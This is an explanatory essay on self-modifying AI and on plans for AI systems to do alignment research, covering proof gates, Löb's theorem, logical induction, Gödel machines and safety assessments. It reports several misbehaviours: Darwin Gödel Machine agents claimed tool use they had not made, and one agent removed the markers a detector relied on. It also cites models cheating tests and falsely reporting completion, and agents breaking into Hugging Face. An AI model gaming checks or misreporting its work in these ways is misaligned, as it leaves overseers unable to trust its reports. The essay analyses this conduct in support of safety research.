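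A corrector that needs a proof doesn't have to find it itself. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes systems that can change their own code only if each change comes with evidence such as a proof. A *proposer*, which may be a language model, writes the change and the proof. A *gate*, ideally a small program that people trust, checks the proof. Checking a fully written-out proof is mechanical and always ends, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out. The gate rejects any change without a valid proof, and some of the changes it rejects will be good.

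Amin's working example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which can change its own rule for applying functions. The gate requires proof that a change preserves the results the interpreter already gives. At first the expression (2 3 4) has no meaning, because 2 is not a function. A change that makes it mean 2 × 3 × 4 passes the gate, so (2 3 4) now gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. A change that doubles every numerical result fails because it would alter existing results.

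The gate needs no information about the proposer and would work equally well if the proposer were trying to deceive it. But the example is small, and its rule is unusually easy to state. Retraining a faulty model is *supposed* to change some of its existing results, and nobody can say exactly which ones should change. Even if a machine could solve the halting problem, someone would still have to specify what counts as a good repair. For language models, the lack of such a specification is a much more pressing limit than Rice's theorem.

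### Why a machine can't simply trust its successor

Amin's system can even modify its gate, if the change passes another gate one level up. This leaves open whether a machine could approve its own replacement without something above it. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from the observation that an agent can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do. If it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about its successor abstractly.

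People have been able to draw conclusions about some machines without predicting their exact behaviour. The Alignment Forum entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations and could conclude that it would play to win. They had causal knowledge of the machine and only a rough behavioural model. Developers of language models can't reason this way so easily, because nobody designed whatever search the models carry out.

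Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied the problem in a setting where everything is exact. An agent *tiles* if it approves building agents very similar to itself, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward design for an agent that acts on proofs has trouble tiling.

Suppose a corrector changes a program only after proving, from a set of axioms $T$, that the change is safe. Write $S(b)$ for "change $b$ is safe" and $\Box S(b)$ for "$T$ proves that change $b$ is safe". The corrector wants to hand over to a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It can't list the changes the successor will make, so it tries to argue in general:

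1. The successor makes change $b$ only if $\Box S(b)$.
2. If $\Box S(b)$, then $S(b)$.
3. Therefore every change the successor makes is safe.

The corrector can prove step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 looks harmless too, since the corrector already relies on $T$ for its own decisions. But it can't prove step 2 from $T$, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

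$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

If $T$ proved step 2 for every change $b$, by Löb's theorem it would prove $S(b)$ for every $b$. The corrector could then "prove" that any change is safe, including one that deletes the program. As long as $T$ proves only true statements, it can prove step 2 only for changes it can also prove safe directly. The corrector would have to check each change itself, which is the work it was supposed to hand over.

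Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves that if $P$ is provable in $T$, then $P$ is true. Adding "$P$ is false" to $T$ as an axiom gives a larger set, which proves that $T$ doesn't prove $P$. Since $T$ doesn't prove $P$ exactly when the larger set is consistent, the larger set proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. This means "$P$ is false" contradicts $T$, so $T$ proves $P$.

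The corrector could avoid this problem by using $T$ together with "whatever $T$ proves is true". It can then approve a successor that uses only $T$. But that successor can approve only a successor with weaker axioms than its own, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't help either, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited time and memory.

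However, the obstacle applies only when the corrector has to approve the successor's changes in advance. If the successor submits each proof before acting, the corrector can check the proof and conclude $S(b)$ without step 2. A fixed gate like the one in Amin's simplest design works this way. The old checker then has to stay in place permanently, but this may be only a small burden, since checking a written proof is usually far easier than finding one. People also have reasons for trusting standard axioms beyond the axioms themselves, and a developer can install those axioms in the successor for the same reasons.

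### Settling for a high probability

Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on proofs, though they considered proof the best formal model available. A year later, *Logical Induction* (2016), also from MIRI, presented an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a market. Each statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Roughly, an algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently makes unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

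Suppose the market kept pricing statements such as "the millionth digit of π is 7" at 30 cents, for later and later digits. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold a share in each statement would gain 20 cents per share on average, with no limit to the total. No trader can make unlimited gains like this against a logical inductor, so its prices for such statements must approach 10 cents, even for digits it has not had time to calculate.

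Self-reference causes much less trouble for prices than for proofs. Suppose $X$ means "today's price of $X$ is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, $X$ is true and its share is worth a dollar, but if the price is 60 cents, $X$ is false and its share is worthless. A reasoner that had to declare $X$ true or false would contradict itself, but a logical inductor's price for such statements approaches 50 cents, where no trader can reliably exploit it.

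A logical inductor also trusts its own later judgement. Roughly,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) \geq p\big) \gtrsim p,$$

so if it learned that it would later consider a statement at least 90% likely, it would consider it at least about 90% likely now. This does much the same job as step 2 in the corrector's failed argument, and Löb's theorem doesn't forbid it, because the inductor never claims that its later beliefs are certain to be true.

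The result is a long way from a corrector that can safely replace itself. Its guarantees hold in the long run, so a logical inductor may first be badly wrong about any finite number of statements, and the algorithm is much too slow for practical use. The result also covers only the accuracy of later beliefs, and a successor with accurate beliefs could still have bad goals. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) address this second limitation in *Understanding Trust* by asking when agents "tile", or preserve their properties over time. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but say that he did not show that such agents tile. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

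### Proving a benefit or testing for it

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a self-improving program that starts with axioms about its hardware, its initial code and the utility it should maximise. One part of the program searches for proofs. The program rewrites any part of itself, including this searcher, as soon as it has proved that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search for a different one. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal.

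That claim depends on the axioms and covers only benefits that the machine can prove, which are few in practice. Whether a new editing tool would help a coding agent fix more bugs depends on how a language model responds to the tool, and nobody has axioms from which to derive its response. Löb's theorem is also a problem, because the value of a rewrite often depends on later rewrites, which the new version will make based on its own proofs. The machine could still adopt a faster sorting routine that gives the same results as the old one.

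*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. The system begins with a single coding agent. In each round, it picks agents from an archive and has them modify their own code. It then tests the new versions on programming tasks, adds those that still work to the archive and discards the others. Because the archive holds many versions, a later round can build on an agent that was not the best at the time. The changes affect the tools and instructions around the language model but not its weights.

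The agents' best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from public software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways to review their own solutions, among other things. It is hard to see how anyone could have proved beforehand that these changes would help, so a machine that required a proof first would probably have made none of them.

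An agent that scores well on programming tasks isn't necessarily good at improving itself. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore considers how well an agent's descendants perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal.

Testing also left the Darwin Gödel Machine open to reward hacking. Its agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, for instance to run tests, when they hadn't. The developers set the system to work on this fault and measured progress with a detector that relied on markers the software recorded whenever an agent used a tool. One agent removed the code that recorded the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The detector then found no false claims, so the agent got a perfect score without solving the problem.

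Requiring proof would not have prevented this. If the utility function had been the detector's score, a Gödel machine could have correctly proved that removing the markers would raise it. A narrower proof would have helped more. A gate like Amin's could require proof that a change leaves the detector and its markers intact, and use tests to find out whether the change helps. Whether they are intact can be settled exactly without predicting how the language model behaves, and the benefit of the change doesn't need to be certain.

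The Darwin Gödel Machine had some protection of this kind, because its agents could not modify the process that maintains the archive and selects which agents to build on. But the markers were in code that the agents could edit. The developers left it to future work to make the selection process modifiable, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, already let agents edit the procedure that modifies them. Developers have a greater need for a gate that the system can't edit when the system can rewrite more of itself.

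## Whether the corrector can be trusted

A gate that a system can't edit still needs a rule for what to let through. Nobody can write an exact rule for "well aligned", so someone has to judge whether each new model is safe to use. The leading AI companies expect to give more and more of this judging, and the research behind it, to AI systems that may need correcting themselves.

### Each generation aligns the next

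Leike set out the plan in 2022, while at OpenAI. He called it a minimal viable product for alignment, after the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product worth using. People would build a machine just aligned enough to help with alignment research, instead of working out how to align a machine of any ability. That machine would then help them align a more capable successor.

Leike thought this might work even if a permanent solution is beyond human researchers. The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many ideas at once. Judging an idea is also often easier than having one, so a researcher could pick the best of a hundred or a million proposals. He also argued that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI assistance, they wouldn't adopt one from a human either. One commenter on *A minimal viable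 product for alignment* agreed that such help was extremely important, but thought delegation could fail in so many ways that people should also do alignment research in advance.

Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, and the results of 2025 made him more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he reports that Anthropic's models improved a great deal on automated audits in about six months. Some fixes were simple, such as new training examples and prompts that nearly eliminated one kind of misconduct by agents. But Leike calls this doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

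His goal is a model that does alignment research as well as his team and that the team trusts more than itself. By January, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code. In an informal poll, managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which suggests the tools were useful but far from replacing the team.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, Evan Hubinger also thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". Leike was writing about six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents were newer models, so the attack doesn't refute his figures, but it shows how quickly such figures can go out of date.

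### Research that experiments can't settle

Whether people can rely on an AI researcher depends partly on how they can check its work. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by the way people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, the question is whether a score improved. The search for repairs to ten alignment failures was mostly of this kind.
- In normal science, people also have to interpret results and choose hypotheses, but they can test their ideas by experiment or check them by proof.
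- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are examples.

Carlsmith's distinction between normal science and conceptual research depends on whether an idea can be checked, not on how deep it is. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it made predictions that others could test, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. In alignment, a question such as whether a safety argument has overlooked some threat often can't be tested before someone has to act on the answer. People have a good record of settling disputes in normal science and a poor one in conceptual research.

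Carlsmith therefore wants to automate the research that can be checked first, then use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can get those results by questioning the model. They could also plant subtle flaws in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find the flaws.

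Some of the evidence for trusting an AI's research would be about the AI rather than the research. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one, but that reasoning fails if the suspect is a superintelligence, which could. To use this kind of evidence, people need at least a model of how the AI behaves. For example, if they can grade easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones, they can train an AI on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones. The result gives them some idea of how it will do on the hard ones, unless the AI deliberately behaves differently when people can check its work.

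A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that normal science depends on conceptual work too. The commenter found very different figures when looking up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed in the brain. Choosing between them requires thinking about what each experiment measured. If this is common, less research can be safely checked than Carlsmith's categories suggest. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk.

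### Whether the AI researcher must already be aligned

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, think the plan is circular. They hold, in Yudkowsky's 2022 list of "lethalities" and their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI able to solve alignment must understand minds well enough to be dangerous. People would therefore have to align it before it could help them. The argument needs three premises:

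1. Solving alignment takes a deep understanding of minds.
2. An AI with that understanding is dangerous unless it is already aligned.
3. People can't check its proposals well enough to use them without trusting it.

Yudkowsky supports the third premise by pointing to his long disagreement with Christiano. In a remark Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says people have failed for ten years to work out which of the two is right, though both are honest and human. "Now you're going to have aliens talking to you about alignment," he continues, and people will have to verify the results of "Aliens who are possibly lying."

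The usual reply to the first premise is that the AI only has to help. Carlsmith's target is an AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts, which is far less capable than a superintelligence. Anthropic's experiments used even less capable agents to search for better training methods, and they produced useful results on problems with a clear score. Carlsmith also points out that developers could build an AI that does physics without making great advances in physics themselves, and alignment research may be similar. But he accepts that even research at the level of top human experts might not solve the whole problem.

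The second premise depends on confusing what an AI knows with what it wants. Carlsmith worries mainly about *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues a goal of its own, such as gaining power. Scheming requires long-term goals and a good understanding of the AI's own situation, and an AI that runs short experiments may not need either. In April 2025 he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. Keeping models ignorant is impractical because training on internet text already exposes them to psychology, computer security and the debate about alignment.

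However, an AI can be dangerous without a long-term plan. According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked. So a weaker version of the second premise still holds, which is that any AI with these abilities needs close supervision, whatever its goals.

The third premise matters most, and it is true of some research but not all. If an AI proposes a training method, people can train a model with it and run tests that the AI hasn't seen, so the AI would gain little by lying about the method. These tests protect less against a scheming AI than against an honest but error-prone one, because a review that catches innocent mistakes may miss deliberate ones. A scheming AI could also withhold its best ideas, and checking its proposals wouldn't reveal that.

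For conceptual proposals, the ten-year argument is decent evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Leike may well be right that people who can't judge an AI's ideas can't judge a human's either, but that only means human research has the same problem. People can also usually assume that a human colleague is trying to do good work, which they can't assume as readily of an AI.

So the objection applies to any plan in which people accept an AI's conceptual research because it seems right to them, but it doesn't rule out AI help with alignment in general.

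*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* raises the simpler objection that the companies plan to solve a problem of unknown difficulty, which they admit may be too hard for them, with a method nobody has ever used. This objection counts against every way of building a superintelligence, since nobody has aligned one by any method, so it is better understood as an argument for not building one yet.

### How the plan could fail without sabotage

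Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the plan could fail even if every AI doing the research is trying to do what people ask. In their version of the plan, the research on each new agent ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the agent isn't scheming. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy the agent and it helps to assess the next one. The danger is that an assessment could look convincing but be badly wrong.

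Their argument begins with "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard for a good answer. Some are easy to supervise. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't define what makes it one. On others, human judgement is *systematically* wrong, so adding more reviewers doesn't help. For example, many nineteenth-century physicists believed, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905.

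Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake. Alignment researchers can't safely run the most informative experiment, giving a powerful new AI a real opportunity to do serious harm and seeing what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply for the new AI. Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to go wrong on this task, among others. If it does, researchers may have no clear sign of the error until a misaligned AI is already in use.

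Carlsmith answered a related objection by saying that, before he hands Bob a knife, he can be quite sure Bob won't stab him. People do make sound predictions about situations they haven't tested, but Carlsmith knows a great deal about how people like Bob behave and far less about a new kind of AI.

### Errors that pass review

People make mistakes in fuzzy research too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI mistakes will be harder to find. Training on human approval teaches an AI to avoid the errors its reviewers notice. Suppose a body of AI research contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. After review, 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones remain. If the AI then learns from the reviews, it will make far fewer obvious errors and about as many subtle ones. Its work will look much more reliable, although most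 of the errors that reviewers used to miss will remain.

AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent that writes a test for scheming might save it as "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers could miss this mistake even though it is easy to fix. Later, the agents may use concepts that people can't follow.

Current models sometimes misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

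These figures don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work. The cheating is easy to spot because the testers know the tasks are impossible, but in research there may be nobody who knows whether a task is possible. For example, if a new agent is misaligned, it is impossible to show that it is safe, and an AI given that task may falsely report success in the same way.

### Ten papers and one assumption

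Even if every piece of research is sound, someone can still combine the pieces badly. Suppose that before any research, a new agent seems as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers then test it, each using a method that gives a reassuring result for 90% of harmless agents and 30% of scheming ones. All ten results are reassuring. If they are independent, each one triples the odds that the agent is harmless, which gives

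$$3^{10} = 59{,}049 \text{ to } 1.$$

Now suppose all ten methods rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a schemer gets reassuring results just as often as a harmless agent. Ten reassuring results are then about a tenth as likely from a schemer as from a harmless agent, so

$$P(\text{scheming}) \approx \frac{0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 9\%.$$

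The risk is about one in eleven instead of one in 59,000, even though each paper is right about its own results. An eleventh paper that relied on the same theory would hardly change the risk.

Such dependence can arise when the AIs doing the research share weights and training data, or when reviewers share biases. Evidence that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes supports this part of the argument. Bowkis and colleagues add that a new ability can create dependence suddenly. If an agent learns to influence its own training, the argument of every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once.

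They see two possible ways to train AI researchers for this kind of work. One is to train them on a related task that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over to designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI researchers learn to predict a bad measure. The other is scalable oversight, but existing methods such as debate don't have a good way to combine the answers to smaller questions when those answers are uncertain and depend on one another.

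### How strong the argument is

Leike had given a partial reply four months earlier. He agrees that Anthropic has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, but says researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment, so they can give those areas to AI without solving the general problem. He adds that his team spends only a small part of its time judging which experiments are worth doing, and that models could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting results.

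Repeating an experiment removes errors that come from chance, but not errors in the method or errors that every copy of a model makes. A reader commenting on his post adds that many decisions require fuzzy judgement. A model that writes research code makes dozens of small choices about what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people can't check them all.

Someone also has to design the scores. People invented "performance gap recovered", the score that Anthropic's agents worked to raise. Once agents invent such measures themselves, a flaw in one will affect all the research that uses it.

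It is also fair to ask how much worse AI research would be than human research. Transformer describes how a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease, which contained clear evidence of fraud, helped guide that field for nearly 20 years. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that errors in AI research will be harder to find, not that human research is free of shared errors. They give plausible reasons but little direct evidence, which is almost unavoidable with errors that nobody has found. They suggest an experiment that could provide some, in which one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another would try to find them with AI help.

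Carlsmith takes some comfort in companies having good commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate fuzzy work, since they need to do it in many fields. But he notes that mistakes elsewhere usually do less harm. A company that misjudges an idea for making models more capable may waste a training run, but it can then try again.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors and an inventor of debate, discussed the companies' plans in a June 2026 interview. According to Tom Reed's summary, Irving thinks the plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working once AI surpasses human level.

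### Ten generations in a row

The plan has to succeed many times. Suppose each assessment that declares a new agent safe is right with probability 95%. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

The risks add up even if no one makes a mistake in the assessments. If developers deploy an agent whenever a perfectly calibrated assessment gives it a 95% chance of being safe, they accept a 5% risk each time. To have a 95% chance that ten agents are all safe, they would need about 99.5% for each. The obstacle here is the accumulated risk, not Löb's theorem, because no agent has to prove that its successor is safe.

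Dependence between the assessments can change the figure, though only within limits. If all ten are right or wrong together, it is 95%. If no two of them are ever wrong together, the ten risks of 5% simply add up, and the figure is 50%. Larger changes have to come from the 95% itself:

| Assumption about the assessments | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| Each is right 95% of the time, independently | 60% |
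| All use one method, which is 90% likely to be sound; each is right 99% of the time if it is and 59% if it isn't | 81% |
| As in the first row, but people catch and fix half of the errors before the next generation | 78% |
| The error rate starts at 1% and grows by half with each generation | 27% |

In the second row, each assessment is still right 95% of the time on average. Sharing a method helps because the errors are concentrated in cases where the method is unsound. Dependence within a single assessment has the opposite effect because it makes the 95% figure too high, as with the ten papers. If the shared method is unsound, about four of the ten assessments will be wrong.

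The third row depends on having time to recover. People can correct a wrong assessment if the agent's misbehaviour is visible and does no irreversible harm, which was roughly the situation after the attack on Hugging Face. Correcting it would be much harder if the agent could hide its misbehaviour or prevent people from shutting it down.

The last row may be the most realistic in shape, although its numbers are invented. The early assessments are far better than 95%, but by the tenth the error rate is 38%. Bowkis and colleagues expect the work to get harder to supervise as agents become more capable, because such agents can be misaligned in more ways and their research is more complicated. Faults may also pass from one generation to the next. Transformer compares this to the children's game of telephone, since an instruction to check work carefully could gradually turn into one to make the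 work *look* carefully checked.

Better AI researchers might equally lower the error rate. The plan's supporters are counting on this, but nobody has measured the rate for even one generation.

### Keeping people able to judge

People can't catch a wrong assessment if they can no longer follow the research. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026), Christiano expects large parts of AI development to soon become "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to review other AI.

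Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think the volume of work will become too much for human oversight before its difficulty does. They examined code changes in about 2,000 public AI software projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate where there were signs of AI use, and to 46% where there weren't. The rate would fall by roughly this much if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. AI companies may differ from public projects, but Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

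They propose testing the people. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it without telling the team responsible. The team must then attend a meeting at short notice, much like the oral examination for a doctorate. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Every important aspect of the work must have at least one person who can explain it. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. A group that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

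If a share $f$ of all research would fail and the auditor picks $n$ pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

For $f = 25\%$, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, and for $f = 5\%$, the same chance takes 90 audits. A clean record is less informative than it sounds, because 17 audits in a row would all pass about 5% of the time even if one piece in six would fail.

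The team has to know the design of its work, how the code behaves and why the team made its main decisions. It doesn't have to explain what goes on inside the model any better than the rest of the industry can. So an audit tests whether people understand the process of correction, but doesn't require them to know what causes the behavior of the system they correct.

No company has tried these audits yet, and the grading standards are untested. The audits also address inattention more than bad judgement. A team could explain every detail of an honesty test and still be wrong about what the result implies for the next model, and an auditor who shared its assumptions would pass the team.

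Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to reduce how much people have to read. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and its score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could then examine the few studies closely. The new studies would preserve the original conclusions, including the mistakes, but might make the mistakes easier to find.

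### Deciding which work to hand over

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, thinks it is a mistake to treat the handover as a single decision. He distinguishes *empirical research*, which is designing and running experiments, *conceptual research*, which is working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and *direct alignment work*, which is making a particular system better aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training. Most of the system correction that AI agents have done so far is empirical research or direct alignment work.

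Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research rather than experimental work. Agents will probably learn to run alignment experiments anyway, because this takes much the same skills as making AI more capable. He therefore thinks people should work on what those agents will lack, especially good metrics to optimize. This fits the search for repairs, where agents that worked from a single benchmark found methods that barely helped on others.

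He also warns against relying too much on scores. People might learn how to train a well-aligned system before they learn how to measure alignment accurately. If so, training for the highest score could produce a worse system than following their best guess about how to train it.

At the extreme, an AI that already cared about being aligned could take part in its own training and decide which changes to accept. This might use its full abilities, but it depends on the AI starting out with good enough intentions, which is hard to establish. Cotton-Barratt thinks that direct work could in principle produce an entirely safe system, but that people would struggle to be confident it was safe without better conceptual research. The old techniques could stop working with any new generation of AI.

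All of this takes time. Carlsmith thinks holding back AI development remains extremely important even if AI can do alignment research. Simon Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, expects automation to speed up capabilities work more than alignment work. Christiano, in the first of his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, called the current fixes "promising but partial" and said developers may need to slow down or stop.

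Paul Christiano said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that risk assessment is probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He also worries that poor security would undermine a slowdown, because someone could steal a powerful system, or the techniques for building one, while its developer held it back.
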